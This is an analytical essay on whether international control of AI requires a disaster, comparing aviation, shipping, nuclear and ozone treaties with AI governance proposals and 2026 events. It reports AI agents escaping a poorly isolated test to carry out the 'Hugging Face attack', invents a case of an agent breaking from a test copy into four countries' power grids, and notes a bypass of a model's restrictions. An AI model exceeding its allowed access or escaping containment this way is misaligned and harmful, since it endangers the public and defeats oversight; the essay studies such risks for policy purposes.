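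Competition between the companies explains much of this pessimism. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that if a company head held back the next system until researchers knew how to control it, the investors would fire him and nothing else would change. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. Only governments could make everyone else stop, and the unnamed executive did not expect them to try.

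The remark is weak evidence about governments, since it is one person's private opinion, passed on by a scientist who campaigns for regulation. The belief also suits a company that would rather not face rules now. Russell calls waiting a serious mistake. Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports that he predicted at a conference in Singapore in May 2026 that after a disaster people would demand that governments "shut it down", and that the trillions invested would be wasted.

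### What governments gave up without a disaster

Governments do not always wait for visible harm before giving up freedom of action. In 1919, when there were hardly any airliners, they let a commission amend the technical rules of flying by vote, with no right to opt out. In 1987 industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs before the chemicals were known to have harmed large numbers of people. The most striking case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most governments renounced the most powerful weapon in existence, partly because of a forecast about how many countries might soon have it.

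The claim that international control needs a disaster helps predict when governments will act only if the disaster must be fairly recent. Hiroshima could count as the disaster behind the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it happened 23 years earlier. If a gap that long is allowed, nearly every treaty on a dangerous technology has a disaster behind it.

These governments all got something in return. The parties to the Paris Convention gained access to one another's airspace, and states without nuclear weapons gained access to reactors and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. A disaster can change what a government thinks it stands to gain, but so can a profitable trade or a rival's progress. For AI, the United States and China might each value reliable information about the other's most capable systems. China would also like better access to American chips. These exchanges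 would not require a disaster first, but neither government has shown much interest in them.

The record better supports a narrower claim, that conspicuous failures lead governments to strengthen enforcement of existing rules. The wreck of the Amoco Cadiz persuaded European governments to coordinate their port inspections, Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, and two crashes that killed French travellers led to the EU's list of banned airlines. In each case, the failure showed what existing checks had missed. Historians tend to record cases like these and overlook failures that changed nothing, so the link may be weaker than it looks. If it holds for AI, a disaster would matter less for founding an international body than for giving its inspectors access.

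### Whether AI's harm is visible enough

The claim that AI's dangers are not yet visible was harder to defend in December 2026 than in March. After the Hugging Face attack, two thirds of the speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, and the Security Council heard from the heads of both companies involved, though the incidents had no victims.

National governments did not need a disaster before they acted on AI. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model in June came three days after the model's release, when nobody had reported a serious attack that used it. Russell told Gilman that the White House had also begun talking to the main developers about an approval system like the one for medicines, which would have been unthinkable six months earlier. The American government evidently saw the danger, but it used its own powers, and in September it told the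 Security Council that it did not want global governance.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows that visible harm can lead to little international action. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands money to unlock them. Wilkinson and colleagues report that it reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations, and one estimate put the worldwide cost at about $8 billion. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name, and investigators later traced the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

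Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, and the attack helped clarify which targets states regard as off limits, such as hospitals. But it produced very little international governance, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a ready mechanism. They conclude that it may be easier to coordinate responses to narrow, technical crises than to broad ones. The British response fits that conclusion better than the international one does. Their other main case, the financial crisis of 2007–08, hit all the major economies at once and led to common rules for banks.

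If governments will accept strong controls only after a disaster, that is a reason for everyone else to prepare early. Wilkinson and colleagues predict that governments will act late, and they spend much of their paper on preparations: draft treaties with agreed "red lines", a formal role for national AI security institutes in a crisis, tools for shutting down a model, and private channels between officials.

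### The five conditions applied to AI

The five conditions for an international agreement give a rough way to judge which AI disasters might lead to one. The Option Space begins its study of warning shots with a question about an AI system that shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week. It does not develop the case in detail, so the version that follows is invented.

Four neighbouring countries lose power in winter. A contractor in one of them had been using an AI agent, made by an American company, to look for faults in a copy of the grid's control software. The agent got into the real system and from there into the other three countries' systems. Operators take a week to restore power everywhere. Several hundred people die, many of them patients who relied on electrical equipment at home.

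| Condition | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Invented power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existing body | A UN panel that reports but cannot inspect or negotiate | The same |
| Clear cause | Whose agents did it is clear, why they did it is disputed | Unclear, perhaps for months |
| Harm across borders | Little | Severe |
| Political alignment | The United States and China disagree | The four countries agree, the two powers may not |
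| Solutions | Better isolation of tests, partly | Warnings, assistance, withdrawal of the model if the company still controls it |

The July incident meets few of the conditions, and governments had signed no treaty by early December, nearly five months after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Political alignment has improved within the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. DuPont's change of sides helped the ozone treaty in a similar way, but DuPont had a substitute to sell, and an AI company that slows down has no equivalent.

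The power failure is a stronger case because the harm plainly crosses borders, but its cause would be hard to establish. Investigators would need the grid companies' logs, the contractor's instructions and the developer's records of what the agent did, which might be in several countries. The contractor could blame the model, the developer could blame the instructions, and both could suspect a foreign intelligence service. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the European association of grid operators took until October to publish its factual report. Governments had adopted two conventions in the same length of time after Chernobyl.

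A recent American case shows what this uncertainty might look like. On 13 November 2026 a communications failure halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. The Federal Aviation Administration had recently begun introducing an AI-enhanced tool for air traffic control, and people speculated about a connection. *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reported that the tool's maker quickly denied one. The transportation secretary blamed an old, overloaded analog system, while the homeland security secretary blamed newer technology for overwhelming it. Homeland Security News Wire's *When the Skies Stop* (2026) noted the next day that no technical investigation had yet established the sequence of failures.

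Outages at banks, Microsoft and the National Security Agency began a day earlier. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* describes many of them as "alleged to be AI-linked". People were ready to blame AI before anyone had evidence. After a real AI disaster, a government that opposed a treaty could use the same uncertainty to deny that AI was involved.

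The hypothetical failure might still produce something like the Chernobyl conventions, with a duty to warn other countries and a procedure for requesting help. It would be less likely to lead to inspections at the developer's offices, since Chernobyl did not lead to compulsory inspections of reactor safety. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises that hit all the major powers alike offer the best chance of comprehensive rules. Strong international control would therefore be more likely if the American and Chinese grids had failed too, though that would also be a much worse disaster.

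### How fast treaties and AI move

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. The usual measure of length is METR's estimate of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The table projects that growth over the delays of earlier international rules, starting with a model that can complete a one-hour task.

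| Earlier delay | Time taken | Doublings | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to two conventions | 5 months | 1.25 | About 2.4 hours |
| Costa Concordia to a binding drill rule | Nearly 3 years | 9 | 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks |
| MH370 to a binding tracking standard | 4 years 8 months | 14 | 16,384 hours, or about 8 working years |
| Hiroshima to the IAEA's first inspection | 17 years | 51 | About 260 billion years |

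The last row is absurd, so the trend can't be extended over the time that international inspection has usually taken. Even the middle rows assume that a recent rate will continue for years. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. Danger also doesn't grow in proportion to task length, and many of the tasks involve software, which models handle unusually well.

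Past timelines are a poor guide to how quickly governments could agree on international control of AI. Compulsory audits of flag states began 104 years after the Titanic sank, but for most of that time governments were not trying to introduce them. Governments adopted two nuclear conventions within five months of Chernobyl, but these required little of the countries that joined.

Speed matters more for some types of rule than others. A duty to report that an AI agent has entered another country's computers makes sense whether the agent can work alone for an hour or a month. A list of dangerous capabilities, or a threshold based on the size of a training run, could go out of date while governments were still ratifying it. This favours short treaties with technical annexes that a committee can amend, as governments have done for aircraft since 1919. A body founded after an AI disaster might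 also be writing rules for systems much more capable than the one that caused the disaster.

### The wrong size of disaster, and the wrong response

Waiting for a disaster helps only if it is large enough to move governments and small enough to recover from, and nobody can choose its size. Russell told Gilman that an AI Chernobyl might be a hacking attack that blacks out a whole country or paralyses its banks for weeks, or a pathogen engineered with AI's help. He put Chernobyl's toll at about 4,000 lives and COVID-19's at 20 million, which is 5,000 times as many. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, also warned that an AI Chernobyl was coming (Kennedy 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

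Waiting for a serious incident to bring about international control of AI is a gamble. Suppose that each incident has a 10 per cent chance of leading to strong control, a 2 per cent chance of doing damage from which the world cannot recover, and an 88 per cent chance of changing nothing. If incidents keep happening, the chance that irrecoverable damage comes before control is 2 in 12, or one in six. If governments prepare well enough to raise each incident's chance of leading to control to 30 per cent, that risk falls to 2 in 32, or one in sixteen.

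These numbers are invented, and the chance of irrecoverable damage would probably grow as AI systems became more capable. But even if control comes only after an incident, as pessimists argue, preparation reduces the danger by more than half in this calculation.

A disaster could also push governments away from shared control. The first American law on atomic energy after Hiroshima, the McMahon Act, forbade sharing industrial secrets even with the allies who had helped build the bomb. The Fable order followed a similar pattern, covering all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. People in other countries lost the service because of a decision their governments had no part in. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) argues that the order would not help, because the danger comes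 from the general growth in AI's abilities rather than any one model.

The order did have one advantage over a treaty, since it worked within days. In an emergency, a national government can act faster than any international body if the developer is inside its borders. But other governments might conclude that they need their own frontier models, which would add to the race. They might also conclude that they need a say in such decisions, and the Fable order is a good argument for that too.

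Countries that take no part in writing emergency rules may have to live with them for a long time. Wilkinson and colleagues note that after the financial crisis, institutions dominated by rich countries wrote much of the new regulation, while poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence.

### An agency before the disaster

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) urge governments to act now. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, served on the UN advisory body on AI that began work in 2023. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model.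 It could build on the network of national AI institutes, which already works on shared measurement methods.

They would let a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies begin before every country agreed. The United States and China should not be allowed "to hold the entire process hostage at the outset", though both would be essential in the long run. The proposal would supply, at modest cost, the body that the five conditions require and that is now missing.

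However, a coalition may never grow into a worldwide system. In aviation, the Paris Convention worked without the United States for more than twenty years but never became one. If an AI agency lacked the two leading powers, few frontier developers would be based in its member countries. At the Singapore conference, Karan Bhatia of Google warned that companies might move to countries with looser rules, as shipowners moved to Liberia's register. The members would still have customers for AI, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, builds a proposal around that.

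Trager's group drew on ICAO, IMO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, by checking whether each government's regulation of its own developers met an agreed standard, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. Member states would then refuse to import goods that used AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chain, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

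Under this design, the organisation need not impose penalties itself, which is also how the penalties that matter in shipping and aviation work. It would also have the same weakness. The EU could ban every Indonesian airline, but would find it much harder to refuse every product designed with American AI. Customs officers can see an aircraft's registration, but an importer may not know which model wrote the software in a washing machine. The threat would work best on countries with small AI industries, where the danger is probably lower.

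### Inspecting something you cannot weigh

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible tasks among four institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative venture would spread access to advanced AI, and a safety project would bring researchers and computing power together. The paper cites the IAEA as one precedent for monitoring. The IAEA's founders also combined controls with access to technology, which helps explain why countries joined.

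The usual objection to an IAEA for AI is that inspectors cannot count software the way they count uranium. IAEA accounting works because material that leaves one place must turn up in another. A thief can steal a model's weights by copying a file, which leaves the original in place. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, but there is no equivalent threshold for model weights, because someone with one copy can run it as many times as their computers allow.

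The safeguards built into AI models are no firmer than the denaturing of nuclear fuel. The consultants of 1946 thought a country would need years to make bombs from denatured fuel. Fable was a restricted version of a more capable model, and within days of its release the American government received a report that someone had bypassed the restrictions.

Supporters of the comparison answer that inspectors could count chips. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, and few companies can make them. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors how they had produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly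 build up a large stock. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a treaty based on computing power in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Any training run above a set threshold would need strict oversight, and a network of national AI institutes could order a pause.

Like uranium accounting, chip counting lets inspectors check only what they know about. In Iraq the agency's accounts were correct, but the weapons programme was elsewhere. A large data centre is easier to find than a room of centrifuges because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of chips, so a threshold would have to fall over time, catching more harmless projects. The Chinese government would also have to agree to Shavit's snapshots, but according to Wilkinson and colleagues it cannot accept outside access to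 weights.

None of this would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a badly isolated test. OpenAI was a known company that had not hidden a training run or exceeded a quota. An inspector would have needed to examine how it separated its tests from the internet and who watched the agents. ICAO's auditors make similar checks on regulators, and port inspectors make them on ships' equipment, such as fire pumps. The IAEA is a better guide if the main worry is a government secretly training a dangerous model, while aviation and shipping are better guides for accidents at known companies. An agency would eventually have to handle both problems, and could begin with accidents, because fewer governments have a reason to resist.

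### A weak body that grows

IMO, ICAO and the IAEA each began with modest powers and gained stronger ones later. That suggests a middle course for AI, in which governments found a weak body soon and strengthen it after each incident. After the financial crisis, governments similarly turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the stronger Financial Stability Board. The Option Space describes a similar sequence after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which nearly led to nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union began in 1963 with a direct teleprinter link between their capitals and a partial ban on nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The Option Space predicts that AI rules will emerge in the same way, through narrow responses to particular incidents. If so, the incident channel between the United States and China might matter more than its terms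 suggest.

The founding text largely determines whether a weak body can grow. IMCO's members needed seven years to delete the word "advisory" from its treaty, but they could change the safety convention's technical rules by tacit acceptance. Thailand's clause in the IAEA Statute, which let any state ask to be inspected, seemed pointless in 1956 but later gave the agency a legal basis for inspections in most of the world. An AI agency's founders could, for example, let any state invite the agency to examine that state's AI developers, and let members vote on technical standards without reopening the treaty.

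A weak body can also do harm. Kingdon found that interest in a problem fades once the public believes someone has dealt with it, and even a weak agency could create that impression. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has relied on peer review since 1996, and its parties did not strengthen it even after the Fukushima accident. A weak body can also take decades to gain power. ICAO set standards for about fifty years before it began auditing its members, and AI developers are unlikely to pause their work for that long.

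The middle course still carries some of the risk of waiting because it depends on incidents, but it can learn from much smaller ones. Airlines and regulators study near misses because they reveal the same faults as crashes without the deaths, and an AI agency could collect reports of agents that tried to leave a test and failed. Companies can only make such reports if they know what their agents are doing. In July, OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, so a duty to report would not by itself have revealed the incident sooner. The agency would also need permission to inspect how companies run and monitor their tests, which governments would find easier to grant while the incidents are still small.
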